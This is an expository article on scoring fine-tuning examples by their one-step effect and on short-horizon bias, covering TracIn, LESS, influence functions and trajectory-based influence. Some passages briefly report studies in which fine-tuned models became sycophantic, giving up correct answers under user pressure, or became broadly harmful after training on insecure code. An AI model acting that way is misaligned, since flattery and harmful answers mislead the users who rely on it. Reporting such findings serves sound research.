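# Short-sighted scoring of training examples in alignment fine-tuning

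## Scoring training examples by their immediate effect

Alignment fine-tuning further trains a pretrained language model to behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing harmful requests and answering honestly. Pretraining on a vast, general collection of text has already given the model its command of language and most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning uses far less data, and developers can choose that data example by example. Many selection methods score each candidate by estimating how much a single training step on it would improve some chosen measure. These scores take little enough compute to calculate for a million examples, but they are short-sighted, because an example's effect after one step can differ a good deal from its effect by the end of training.

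Fine-tuning data comes in two main forms, demonstrations and preference pairs. A demonstration, used in supervised fine-tuning, is a prompt with a good response that the model trains to reproduce (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better, and training on it makes the better response more likely relative to the worse. Some methods first train a separate reward model on such pairs. Others, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls direct-alignment algorithms, optimise the language model on the pairs themselves. In safety training, the better response is often a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes how the developers used a system prompt to make their own model write refusals and marked those refusals as the preferred responses.

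Developers also don't need to update every parameter. *LoRA* (2021) introduced an adapter that keeps the original weights frozen and trains only small matrices added to each layer. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold.

Developers select training data partly because training on everything available can make a model worse. Jing, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Selection for Multimodal Models via Incremental Optimization Utility*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 351,000 mathematics problems with machine-written solutions, and its average score on four public benchmarks fell from 63.5 to 60.1. Developers also select data for safety, since fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can erode a model's refusals even when no example looks harmful. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, point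 out that content filters struggle with such data because they rely on an example's text. Developers want a measure of what the example does to the model. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, make the same criticism of common proxies for quality, such as a problem's difficulty or the length of its solution.

### The one-step score

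A model's loss on an example is high when the model assigns the desired response a low probability. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, and the learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far.

The score also needs a target set, a small group of held-out examples of the behaviour the developer wants (many papers call it the validation set). A training example is good if training on it lowers the loss on the target set. For safety, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used 300 harmful prompts from three public collections as the target set to score the examples in Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning dataset.

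The derivation takes three lines. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $g_z$ for the gradient of the loss on a candidate example $z$, and $g_V$ for the gradient of the target loss $L_V$. One step of plain gradient descent on $z$ gives

$$\theta^{+} = \theta - \eta\, g_z .$$

For a small enough step, the target loss changes almost linearly:

$$L_V(\theta^{+}) \approx L_V(\theta) + g_V \cdot (\theta^{+} - \theta).$$

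Substituting the first line into the second,

$$L_V(\theta^{+}) - L_V(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_V \cdot g_z .$$

The inner product $g_V \cdot g_z$ multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. A step on $z$ lowers the target loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if negative. Since $\eta$ is the same for every candidate, a selector (a rule that picks training examples from a pool) can rank candidates by the inner product alone.

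An invented model with two parameters illustrates the arithmetic. The target loss is $\theta_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_2^2$, and the model's current parameters are $(1, -1)$, where the target gradient is $(2, -1)$. The gradients of three candidate examples are listed below.

| Example | Gradient | Inner product | Predicted change, $\eta = 0.01$ | Actual change, $\eta = 0.01$ | Actual change, $\eta = 0.5$ |
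|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 5 | −0.0500 | −0.0491 | −0.125 |
| B | (1, −2) | 4 | −0.0400 | −0.0397 | −1.250 |
| C | (1, 4) | −2 | +0.0200 | +0.0209 | +3.250 |

With the small learning rate, the prediction is close and the order (A, then B, then C) is right. With the large one, B helps ten times as much as A. The inner products have not changed, but a long step on A overshoots along the first parameter, which a linear estimate cannot capture.

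Real training steps are usually small, and the approximation can be very good for a single step. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, tested it on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 100 test images, step by step, and found a correlation of 0.978.

### TracIn, LESS and One-Step-Train

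That check comes from the paper that introduced TracIn, which began as a way to explain predictions. Suppose training uses one example per step. Every step changes the loss on a given test example a little, and one can credit that change to whichever training example the step used. Added up over all training examples, the credits equal the total fall in the test loss from the start of training to the end. That much is exact bookkeeping. It is also impractical, since it requires knowing the test example before training starts, so Garima and colleagues replaced each actual change with its one-step estimate. (When a step uses a batch of $b$ examples, each gets $1/b$ of its inner product.) They then replaced the full list of steps with a handful of saved checkpoints:

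$$\text{TracIn}(z) \approx \eta_1\, g_{\text{test}}(\theta_1) \cdot g_z(\theta_1) + \dots + \eta_k\, g_{\text{test}}(\theta_k) \cdot g_z(\theta_k).$$

Here $\theta_1$ to $\theta_k$ are the parameters at the $k$ checkpoints, $\eta_1$ to $\eta_k$ are the learning rates near them, and $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the test example. In their main experiment, Garima and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of the images in a dataset and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two rival methods.

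TracIn adds up one-step scores from across training, but it doesn't measure the long-run effect of training on $z$, because the sum leaves out how a step on $z$ alters the steps that follow. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only a few checkpoints also makes TracIn somewhat less accurate. The formula is useful for data selection because it also works for an example that was never in the training set, estimating what a step on that example would have done at each checkpoint.

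*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used this score to select training data for language models. It started from a handful of target examples per skill (as few as nine, one for each language of a question-answering benchmark) and searched a pool of about 270,000 training examples for the ones most useful for that skill. This required two changes to the score.

The first change concerns the optimizer. Developers mostly fine-tune language models with Adam, which moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients, divided, parameter by parameter, by a running measure of their size. The step that Adam takes can point in quite a different direction from the raw gradient. LESS therefore puts Adam's step, written $\Gamma(z, \theta)$, in place of $g_z$. (A mismatch between the optimizer in the formula and the one in training also damages scores with longer horizons, as Deng,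 Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*.)

The other change corrects for response length. The loss on a response is an average over its tokens, and short responses tend to have larger gradients, so the plain inner product heavily favours short examples, and the data it selects trains a worse model. Xia and colleagues switched to cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two vectors and ignores their sizes. Strictly speaking, the resulting score no longer estimates a fall in loss.

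The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs (passes through the data), saving a checkpoint after each. The score needs checkpoints from training, and real ones would depend on the selection that has yet to happen; this warmup breaks the circle.
2. At each checkpoint, compute Adam's step for every candidate and compress it by random projection to 8,192 numbers.
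3. Compute the average gradient of the target examples for each subtask, compressed the same way.
4. For each candidate, add up the cosine similarities over the four checkpoints, weighted by learning rate, and keep the score for the subtask it helps most.
5. Train the final model on the top 5%.

On Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, training on the selected 5% gave 56.2 on the multilingual benchmark, against 54.0 for the full pool and 52.7 for a random 5%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it gave 50.2, which was better than random choice (46.5) but worse than the full pool (51.6). The warmup mattered a great deal. When the gradients came from the base model before warmup (and without Adam's correction, because that model had no record to compute it from), the average over three benchmarks was 46.2, about the same as random choice (46.0). A one-step score therefore depends on the state of the model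 used to compute it, and with the wrong state it can be no more useful than choosing at random.

Those results are now old, but the method is still the usual starting point. Its main computational burden is computing a gradient for every candidate each time the checkpoint changes, which Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) try to reduce in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*. Reddy and colleagues reduced it differently, by stopping the gradient computation after the last four blocks of the network, and scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 processors. GREATS (2024) computes the inner products within the training loop.

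One-Step-Train, the method of Jing and colleagues, is the most literal of the family. It makes no linear approximation. For each candidate the selector takes a small stand-in model with about a billion parameters, performs one gradient step on the candidate, and measures the loss on 100 target examples before and after:

$$\Delta_z(\theta) = L_V(\theta) - L_V(\theta - \eta\, g_z).$$

It then returns to the original parameters and moves on to the next candidate. The examples with the largest drops go into the training set of a bigger model. In the worked example, this procedure would have correctly ranked B above A at the large learning rate. The stand-in model again does best after a brief warmup. Scores from a checkpoint 5% of the way through training led to a final average of 64.1, compared with 63.7 for scores from a fully trained one. Jing and colleagues attribute the difference to a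 trained stand-in having learned the errors in the data, but a 0.4-point difference is weak evidence for an explanation.

### What curvature adds

All three methods estimate the effect of training the model a little on $z$. An older measure from statistics, the leave-one-out effect, is the change in a result when one removes a single example and retrains the model without it. Computing this for every example takes one retraining per example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought to machine learning an approximation that avoids the retraining.

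Suppose training has reached the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. Give the loss on $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and let the minimum move. The rate at which the target loss changes with $\epsilon$ is the influence function:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\, g_V^{\top} H^{-1} g_z .$$

A negative value means that giving $z$ more weight would lower the target loss. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, which changes the target loss by about $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$.

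Apart from the sign and the learning rate, the only difference from the one-step score is $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the Hessian (the curvature matrix) of the average training loss. $H$ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where the curvature is high, a push from $z$ soon raises the loss on the other examples steeply, so the minimum barely moves. The minimum moves further where the curvature is low, because the loss on the other examples rises little. Koh and Liang describe this term as the "resistance" of the rest of the training data.

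Suppose that in the two-parameter example the training loss has curvature 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. Then $g_V^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$ is $6/4 - 1 = 0.5$ for A and $2/4 + 2 = 2.5$ for B, so B now ranks above A. A's earlier lead came from the first parameter, which the rest of the data constrains more tightly.

Koh and Liang show the same thing on real data, with a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image of a 7 appears to help with a test image of a 7, and every training image of a 1 appears to hurt. When the term is included, many of the 7s turn out to be harmful.

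There is also an exact link between the two scores. If one scales the loss so that its curvature never exceeds 1, the inverse becomes a series:

$$H^{-1} = I + (I - H) + (I - H)^2 + \dots$$

The first term alone is the one-step inner product. Each further term accounts for one more round in which the rest of the data acts on the disturbance that $z$ caused.

Researchers leave the curvature out mostly because of the computation it requires. For a model with $p$ parameters, inverting $H$ directly takes on the order of $p^3$ operations, and even good approximations are computationally demanding for language models. The theory also assumes a convex loss and a model at its minimum, and neither holds for neural networks. Reddy and colleagues give a further reason. They dropped the curvature correction from the method they built on because they needed only a ranking of examples, not a calibrated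 estimate of each one's effect. But in the worked example the curvature changes the ranking itself, which weakens their argument. Leaving it out may do little harm in their application, but this would need to be tested.

### When the one-step ranking is right

Jing and colleagues prove a condition under which ranking by inner products gives the same order as actually taking each step and measuring the loss. Let $\beta$ be an upper bound on the curvature of the target loss. The error of the linear estimate for example $i$ is then at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\eta^2 \lVert g_i \rVert^2$. Now take two examples whose inner products differ by at least $\gamma$. The linear part of the estimate separates them by at least $\eta\gamma$, and the two errors together cannot close that gap as long as

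$$\eta \le \frac{2\gamma}{\beta\left(\lVert g_i \rVert^2 + \lVert g_j \rVert^2\right)} .$$

For A and B in the worked example, $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 2$, and the squared lengths of the gradients are 10 and 5. The condition guarantees the order for learning rates up to about 0.067. This is conservative, because the order actually holds until about 0.154.

Fine-tuning uses very small learning rates (Humane and colleagues used a peak of 0.000005), so the condition is probably easy to meet for two examples with clearly different scores. It is harder to meet when the scores are almost equal. A pool of a million examples will contain a great many such pairs, and the order within those near the cut-off determines which examples are selected.

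The larger limitation is that the condition compares the target loss only before and after one step, so it doesn't cover any later step. Shrinking the learning rate does not help, because a smaller step makes the ranking more exact but also reduces the part of training that the ranking describes.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that if one example's one-step score exceeds another's by a wide enough margin, their order stays the same as long as the parameters do not drift far. Measurements by Su and colleagues are consistent with this. They paired old gradients of the training examples with fresh target gradients, and the resulting ranking agreed closely with a full recomputation 40 steps later (rank correlations between 0.952 and 0.991), though it missed 10 to 22% of the top tenth. So if a step on A helps more than a step on B now, it will probably still do so 40 steps from now.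 This does not solve the problem, because a stable ranking of one-step scores can still be wrong about what each step will have contributed by the end of the run.

### Four causes of a wrong ranking

A one-step score may rank the wrong examples highest because it ignores later training steps, scores each example in isolation, measures the wrong target, or estimates the effect poorly. These problems need largely different fixes, so it helps to distinguish them. All four occur in safety training.

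The horizon is the number of later training steps over which one counts an example's effect, and some data shows its value only after many of them. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers took a partly pretrained copy of a small model, Pythia-1B, and continued its pretraining in two versions, one on 500 million tokens of web text and the other on the same amount of safety text. After supervised fine-tuning, the safety version was not uniformly better at refusing harmful requests. Preference training then eroded the refusals of the safety version less. Anyone who had judged the two texts at the end of the supervised stage would have seen little reason to prefer the safety text. (The experiment compares whole bodies of text, and the gap is a full training stage, so it shows the problem on a larger scale than single examples and single steps.)

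Scoring in isolation means scoring each example as if it were the only one. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, build safety data from templates, filling the same sentence once with a harmful term and once with a harmless one. The model can then train on a request it should refuse and a near-identical one it should answer. Without the harmless versions, it may learn to refuse everything phrased that way. If every refusal in the pool scores slightly higher than every harmless version, a selector that takes the top scores will fill its whole quota with refusals, because a refusal's score doesn't fall as more refusals are selected. Su and colleagues saw a similar result outside safety. From a pool that was half mathematics problems and half general instructions, with mathematics as the target, their selector took 1,000 mathematics problems and no general instructions.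 The resulting model scored 13 points lower on the mathematics test than one trained on a random selection.

A score can also fail because it accurately measures the effect on the wrong target, missing what the developer most needed to know. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied preference pairs that other developers had built for general quality, many of them by pairing a large model's answers with those of a much smaller one. The pairs contained no open flattery or caving in, yet after training on them, OLMo 3 7B gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user 32% of the time, up from 12%. A target set of good answers to ordinary questions contains no such exchanges, so a developer could not have predicted this change from a score computed on it. Even with well-chosen target examples,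 a milder problem remains, because the score tracks the loss on them while the developer cares about behaviour. Xia and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of LESS that lower loss on the target examples does not always improve performance.

The remaining problem is a poor estimate of the right quantity. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. They scored 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how well their gradients aligned with those of the harmful answers each model later gave. A good score should rank the insecure programs higher. A random insecure program outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time in the Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in the Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. Insecure code had made both models harmful, so the most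 likely explanation is that the heavily compressed gradients preserved the connection between the code and the harmful answers in Mistral but mostly lost it in Qwen. However, the connection within a single training step may really be weaker in Qwen, in which case a better estimate would not help.

### Retraining as the test

Checking whether a score is right requires retraining the model. For a single example, the check is the leave-one-out effect, which compares training with and without that example. Deng and colleagues use a trajectory-specific version, in which a particular training run is repeated exactly, except that one example is missing from one step, and the final losses are compared. Koh and Liang ran the simpler check on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, for the 500 most influential training images, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. Agreement has been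 weaker for deep networks. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) cites two large studies in which influence rankings agreed poorly with retraining.

One-step scores have been tested this way less than their popularity would suggest. Jing and colleagues compared influence functions with retraining, and then their own scores with influence functions, both on a linear model of handwritten digits. For the models they cared about, the evidence is how well the final model performed after training on the selected data.

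For a selector, the better test is arguably to train on the whole selected set and compare the result with training on a random set of the same size. This accounts for interactions between examples and for every step of training. Garima and colleagues point out that removing one example at a time fails when the data contains two copies of an important example, because deleting either one changes nothing and both look worthless. Training on the whole set will expose a wrong target only if the developer also measures behaviours that the target set left out.

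Testing a scoring method also takes more than one training run. When Su and colleagues repeated training on the same selected data with different random seeds, the test scores had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. In a different setting, Humane and colleagues report that removing data by influence led to a score 2.7 points higher on a school mathematics test than removing it at random. They ran each method only once, which they list as a limitation.

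## Short-horizon bias: what was shown for learning rates

The idea that a short horizon causes a systematic error comes from research on learning rates, not on data. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, examined methods that tune a learning rate automatically. Such a method trains a network for some number of steps, measures the loss at the end, and adjusts the learning rate to lower that loss. Each adjustment requires its own stretch of training, and there can be thousands of them, so the stretches have to be short, perhaps a hundred steps for a run that will last tens of thousands. Wu and colleagues found that a learning rate tuned on short stretches was too small for the long run by orders of magnitude, and they called this error short-horizon bias.

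### The noisy quadratic

Their explanation uses a model simple enough to solve exactly. The loss is a quadratic bowl with its own curvature $h_i$ in each direction, and every training step uses a randomly displaced copy of the bowl:

$$\hat{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i(\theta_i - c_i)^2 .$$

The displacement $c_i$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and stands in for the luck of which examples fall into a batch. The true minimum is at zero. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves $\theta_i$ to $(1-\eta h_i)\theta_i + \eta h_i c_i$. If $m_i$ is the expected value of $\theta_i^2$, one step changes it to

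$$m_i^{+} = (1-\eta h_i)^2\, m_i + \eta^2 h_i^2 \sigma_i^2 .$$

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is noise that the step adds. The expected loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i m_i$, plus a constant that does not depend on the learning rate.

With a constant learning rate, $m_i$ settles at $\eta h_i \sigma_i^2/(2-\eta h_i)$. A smaller $\eta$ lowers this value, and in a steep direction $m_i$ drops to near the new value within a few steps. In a flat direction $\eta h_i is tiny, so the existing error shrinks very slowly, and cutting the learning rate tenfold makes it shrink about ten times more slowly.

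Two invented directions show the conflict. The steep one has $h = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and starts at $m = 1$. The flat one has $h = 0.01$, $\sigma^2 = 100$ and starts at $m = 400$. The table gives the expected loss without the constant.

| Steps | $\eta = 0.1$ | $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 1.84 |
| 200 | 1.37 | 0.54 |
| 220, the last 20 at $\eta = 0.1$ | 1.31 | 0.07 |

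The smaller learning rate gives a lower loss for the first 14 steps, so a tuning method with a ten-step horizon would choose it. By step 200, its loss is much higher than the larger rate's. Nearly all the loss that remains at the larger rate comes from noise in the steep direction, and 20 steps at a lower rate remove most of it.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) gives a similar explanation of why it helps to keep the learning rate high and lower it only near the end. It compares the loss landscape to a river valley. A high rate makes the parameters bounce between the hillsides, which temporarily raises the loss, but it also moves them downstream faster. The final decay brings them down to the river, and the loss falls to reflect that progress.

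### When looking one step ahead is enough

The greedy learning rate is the one that minimises the expected loss after the very next step. For gradient descent without momentum it is

$$\eta_{\text{greedy}} = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2\, m_i}{\sum_i h_i^3\,(m_i + \sigma_i^2)} .$$

Steep directions dominate the denominator because of the cube. Once the error in them has fallen to the level of the noise, the greedy rate is small, even if the error in the flat directions is still large. In the invented example, the rate starts at 0.52 and drops below 0.1 within 20 steps.

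Wu and colleagues prove that the greedy rate is the best choice for every horizon if all directions have the same curvature and noise. The formula then reduces to $\eta = m/\big(h(m+\sigma^2)\big)$, and a step at that rate leaves an error of $m\sigma^2/(m+\sigma^2)$. This error rises with $m$, so a lower loss now always means a lower loss later. The argument fails when directions differ in curvature or noise, because two sets of parameters can have the same loss now but very different losses later. A few steps at a low rate will remove error in steep directions, but removing error in flat ones may take thousands.

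James Martens and Roger Grosse showed earlier that greedy choices are also optimal on a quadratic without noise, provided the optimizer chooses both its learning rate and its momentum greedily. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. Together, the two greedy choices reproduce conjugate gradient, a classical method that after every step has reached the lowest loss any gradient-based optimizer could reach in that many steps. Greedy learning rates alone are generally not optimal. For example, with two directions of curvature $h_1$ and $h_2$, one plain step at rate $1/h_1$ and another at $1/h_2$ land exactly on the minimum, but two plain steps at greedy rates generally do not.

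Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias needs noise and uneven curvature together, and that training a neural network usually involves both.

### Experiments on learning rates

Wu and colleagues first tested this on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions, whose curvatures were spread in the way that makes conjugate gradient slowest. They optimised one schedule of learning rates and momenta to minimise the loss at step 250, with a cap that stopped the loss in any direction from rising above its starting value. This long-horizon schedule ended at a loss of 4.25. The best constant setting ended at 42.19, and the greedy schedule, which was re-optimised at every step to minimise the loss at the next, ended at 63.86. The long-horizon schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then began to lower it. When they removed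 the noise, the greedy schedule matched the long-horizon one.

For neural networks, they tuned a learning rate schedule on a small classifier of handwritten digits, choosing the initial rate and an exponent that sets how fast it decays. They did this over horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The exponent chosen at 100 steps was more than 100 times the one chosen at 20,000. After a full run of 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned over 100 steps had a training loss over 1,000 times higher than the one tuned over all 20,000. Test error differed less drastically, but even the 1,000-step schedule was noticeably worse than the longer ones.

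They also adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training, with a horizon of five steps, on the digits and on small colour photographs. The learning rate soon fell to very low values from widely different starting points, and progress slowed. To fix this, they tried removing the noise by using a single batch for all five look-ahead steps, but the learning rate instead became very large and training became unstable.

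More recent work suggests that noise is one source of the bias but is not required for it. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained language models of 60 to 350 million parameters, raising the learning rate gradually during a warmup and then holding it constant. At high peak rates, a longer warmup could make the loss worse early in training but better at the end. The best 128,000-step runs spent 30,000 to 50,000 steps warming up. A developer who judged by early loss would therefore have raised the learning rate too soon, the opposite of the error Wu and colleagues found.

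Topollai and Choromanska reproduce the reversal on a quadratic without noise or momentum. Each step multiplies the loss in a direction by $(1-\eta h)^2$, which is close to 1 when $\eta h$ is just below 2. The error in such a direction persists at the peak rate, but a slow warmup includes many steps at intermediate rates that remove it. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which requires greedy momentum.

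Short runs can still provide useful evidence despite the reversal. Topollai and Choromanska used the first 32,000 steps to fit a formula for how the trade-off changes with the length of training, then used the formula to choose warmups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. The resulting losses were on average within about 0.002 of the best tested, compared with 0.014 for a fixed warmup of 1,000 steps.

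### From learning rates to data

None of these experiments involved selecting training examples, so applying the result to data selection is an inference. The learning rate only scales each training step, whereas changing the data also changes the step's direction and therefore where training ends up.

Even for optimizer settings, a longer horizon does not always help. In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021) tuned learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They shortened training so that they could tune over all of it. On three small regression datasets, tuning over the full horizon instead of five steps cut the average test error, from 30 to 14 on one, from 100 to 49 on another, and by over a third on the last. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing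 images, the longer horizon made almost no difference.

The noisy quadratic doesn't obviously explain this pattern. In their main experiments, Clarke and colleagues trained on the regression data in full batches, without sampling noise, and on Fashion-MNIST in small random batches, where the theory would predict more bias. The full-horizon method also used 30 to 50 times as much computation. In a further test on one regression dataset, with training at its normal length of 4,000 steps, the full horizon did much worse than the five-step one (an average error of 5.2 against 0.93). Clarke and colleagues think this is probably because the full-horizon method adjusted the settings only 30 times, compared with 400 for the five-step one. If so, many biased adjustments may work better than a few accurate ones.

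In *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training*, Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021) argue that the bias mainly affects optimizer settings. A learning rate changes how fast training approaches its end point, and a short horizon rewards getting close quickly. Data weights and augmentation (altering training images, such as by rotating them) change the end point. The paper cites several earlier methods that tuned such choices over short horizons without apparent problems.

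One experiment tuned the rotation of images used in pretraining. A method that differentiated through a single step of fine-tuning reached 87.6% accuracy in half an hour. Differentiating through all 1,000 steps of pretraining and fine-tuning reached 88.0% in 20 hours, and the ideal rotation gave 88.3%. In another experiment, a short-horizon method learned to give correctly labelled examples more than 100 times the weight of mislabelled ones.

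This is fairly weak evidence for using short horizons in data selection. A wrong rotation or a wrong label tends to do harm immediately, so a one-step measurement can detect it, and the tests provide little evidence about data whose value appears late. The argument also depends on the pretrained model having nearly converged before each adjustment. Alignment fine-tuning often makes only a few passes through the data, and the final model depends on the path training takes as well as the point it would eventually converge to.

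A more serious difficulty is a counterexample from data mixing, the problem of deciding how much weight each source of training data should get. Das, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, take a model with one parameter and two sources. The first has the loss $\theta^2/2$ and the second $(\theta-1)^2/2$. The target loss is also $\theta^2/2$, so all the weight should go to the first source. Suppose training starts far away, at $\theta = -R$. The gradients of the two sources are $-R$ and $-(R+1)$, and the target gradient is $-R$, so the one-step inner products are

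$$R^2 \quad\text{and}\quad R(R+1).$$

The second source scores higher because it pulls harder, even though it pulls towards 1 and the target is 0. Das and colleagues prove that if $R$ is large enough, updating the weights after every training step drives the first source's weight to zero. With a horizon that grows in proportion to $\log R$, the first source's weight can get arbitrarily close to 1.

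This example has no noise and only one direction, conditions under which greedy learning rates are optimal. Short-horizon bias can therefore affect data weights even when it does not affect learning rates. The example also reverses the argument of Raghu and colleagues. The one-step score fails because the two sources have different end points, and the score measures only how strongly each source pulls at the start.

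Das and colleagues then ask how long the horizon should be, given a fixed budget of $N$ training steps. A longer horizon makes each weight update more accurate but leaves room for fewer updates, a trade-off that hurt the full-horizon method of Clarke and colleagues. For strongly convex losses (those with at least some fixed, positive curvature in every direction), the best horizon grows in proportion to $\log N$ with exact gradients and to $\sqrt{N \log N}$ with noisy ones. The bias therefore occurs here even without noise, but noise makes the best horizon much longer.

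In a small experiment consistent with this result, Das and colleagues trained an image classifier on ordinary, rotated and mislabelled digits, with rotated digits as the target. Short horizons gave the rotated source too little weight and led to a higher target loss. Moderate horizons did best, and very long ones did worse again. However, language models' losses are not convex, and nobody has shown that the same scaling holds for them.

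Osband (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, finds a related reversal in the weighting of individual examples. If a classifier gives the correct label probability $p$, the gradient of expected accuracy weights the example by $p(1-p)$, the rate at which its accuracy can improve now. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, weights it by $1-p$, the accuracy it could still gain. The first rule gives an example at $p = 0.9$ about nine times the weight of one at $p = 0.01$. That makes sense shortly before training stops, but the second example has far more to gain over a long run. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the first rule reached an expected accuracy of 4.2%, against 62% for cross-entropy at the same learning rate.

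Osband's remedy starts close to cross-entropy and moves towards the short-sighted weighting as training nears its end. It improved ordinary accuracy on ImageNet over cross-entropy by 1.0 to 2.4 points with a constant learning rate, but by only about 0.6 points with a decaying one. Part of the gain may be a learning-rate effect, because changing the weights also changes the effective step size, and Osband acknowledges that the experiments do not separate the two. The one-step scores used in fine-tuning should mostly avoid the problem this remedy addresses, since they usually measure cross-entropy on the target set rather than accuracy, but they are still exposed to the problem in Das and colleagues' example.

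Short-horizon rules for choosing training data can still be useful in practice. Fan, Grangier and Ablin (2024), in *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing*, adjusted the mixture of pretraining data during training according to how well the data's gradients aligned with those of a few target examples. This worked better than importance sampling, which resamples the general data to resemble the target data, in two settings where data was scarce. The comparison did not include a longer-horizon method, so it doesn't show how much was lost by using a short horizon. The method could also revise its weights as the model changed, which a selector that scores a pool once, before the main training run, cannot do.

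## How an example's effect changes over the rest of training

Anyone who scores a pool of examples once, before training starts, assumes that the gain from a training step on an example will last until the end of training. Later steps can erase, preserve or enlarge that gain. The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which Hara and colleagues defined in 2019, includes these later changes, and a formula approximates it without retraining.

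### Following one step to the end of the run

Suppose a run uses example $z$ at step $s$, with learning rate $\eta_s$. Without $z$, the parameters after that step would differ by $\eta_s g_z$. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) follows this difference through the rest of training.

Call the gap $\delta$. At the next step both runs use the same batch, but they compute its gradient at slightly different parameters. The two gradients differ by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the curvature matrix of the loss on that batch. The gap after the step is therefore $\delta - \eta H\delta$, or $(I - \eta H)\delta$. Each later step multiplies it by another bracket of this kind, and at the end of $T$ steps the target gradient converts what is left into a change in the target loss:

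$$L_V(\theta'_T) - L_V(\theta_T) \approx \eta_s\, g_V(\theta_T)^{\top} (I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\, g_z(\theta_s).$$

Here $\theta'_T$ are the final parameters of the run without $z$, so a positive value means $z$ helped. The formula uses the example's gradient at step $s$ and the target gradient at the end of training. If $s$ is the last step, the bracketed terms drop out and the formula is essentially the one-step score.

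In a direction with curvature $h$, a bracket multiplies the gap by $1 - \eta h$. The gap shrinks quickly where the curvature is large and positive, and barely changes where it is close to zero. It grows where the curvature is negative, which is common in neural networks.

Two invented candidates show how much this can matter. The training loss and the target loss are both $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + 0.01y^2)$, and training starts at $x = 1$, $y = 10$ with a learning rate of 0.1. Candidate A has a gradient of length 1 along $x$, and candidate B has a gradient of length 1 along $y$. The target gradient at the start is $(1, 0.1)$, so one step on A reduces the target loss by about 0.1, and one step on B reduces it by about 0.01. Ordinary training on the loss then continues.

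| Ordinary steps that follow | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.0098 |
| 20 | 0.0015 | 0.0096 |
| 50 | 0.000003 | 0.0090 |
| 100 | 0.00000000007 | 0.0082 |

Every ordinary step multiplies the gap along $x$ by 0.9. It also multiplies the target gradient along $x$ by 0.9, because $x$ is approaching zero. Each step therefore multiplies A's gain by 0.81 and B's by 0.998. B overtakes A at the twelfth step, and after 100 steps A's gain is about $7 \times 10^{-11}$. The later steps would have removed the error along $x$ anyway, so A only removed it sooner.

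The noisy quadratic has the same conflict between steep and flat directions, but this example has no noise. Its target is correct and its one-step estimates are accurate, so the ranking is wrong only because the horizon is short.

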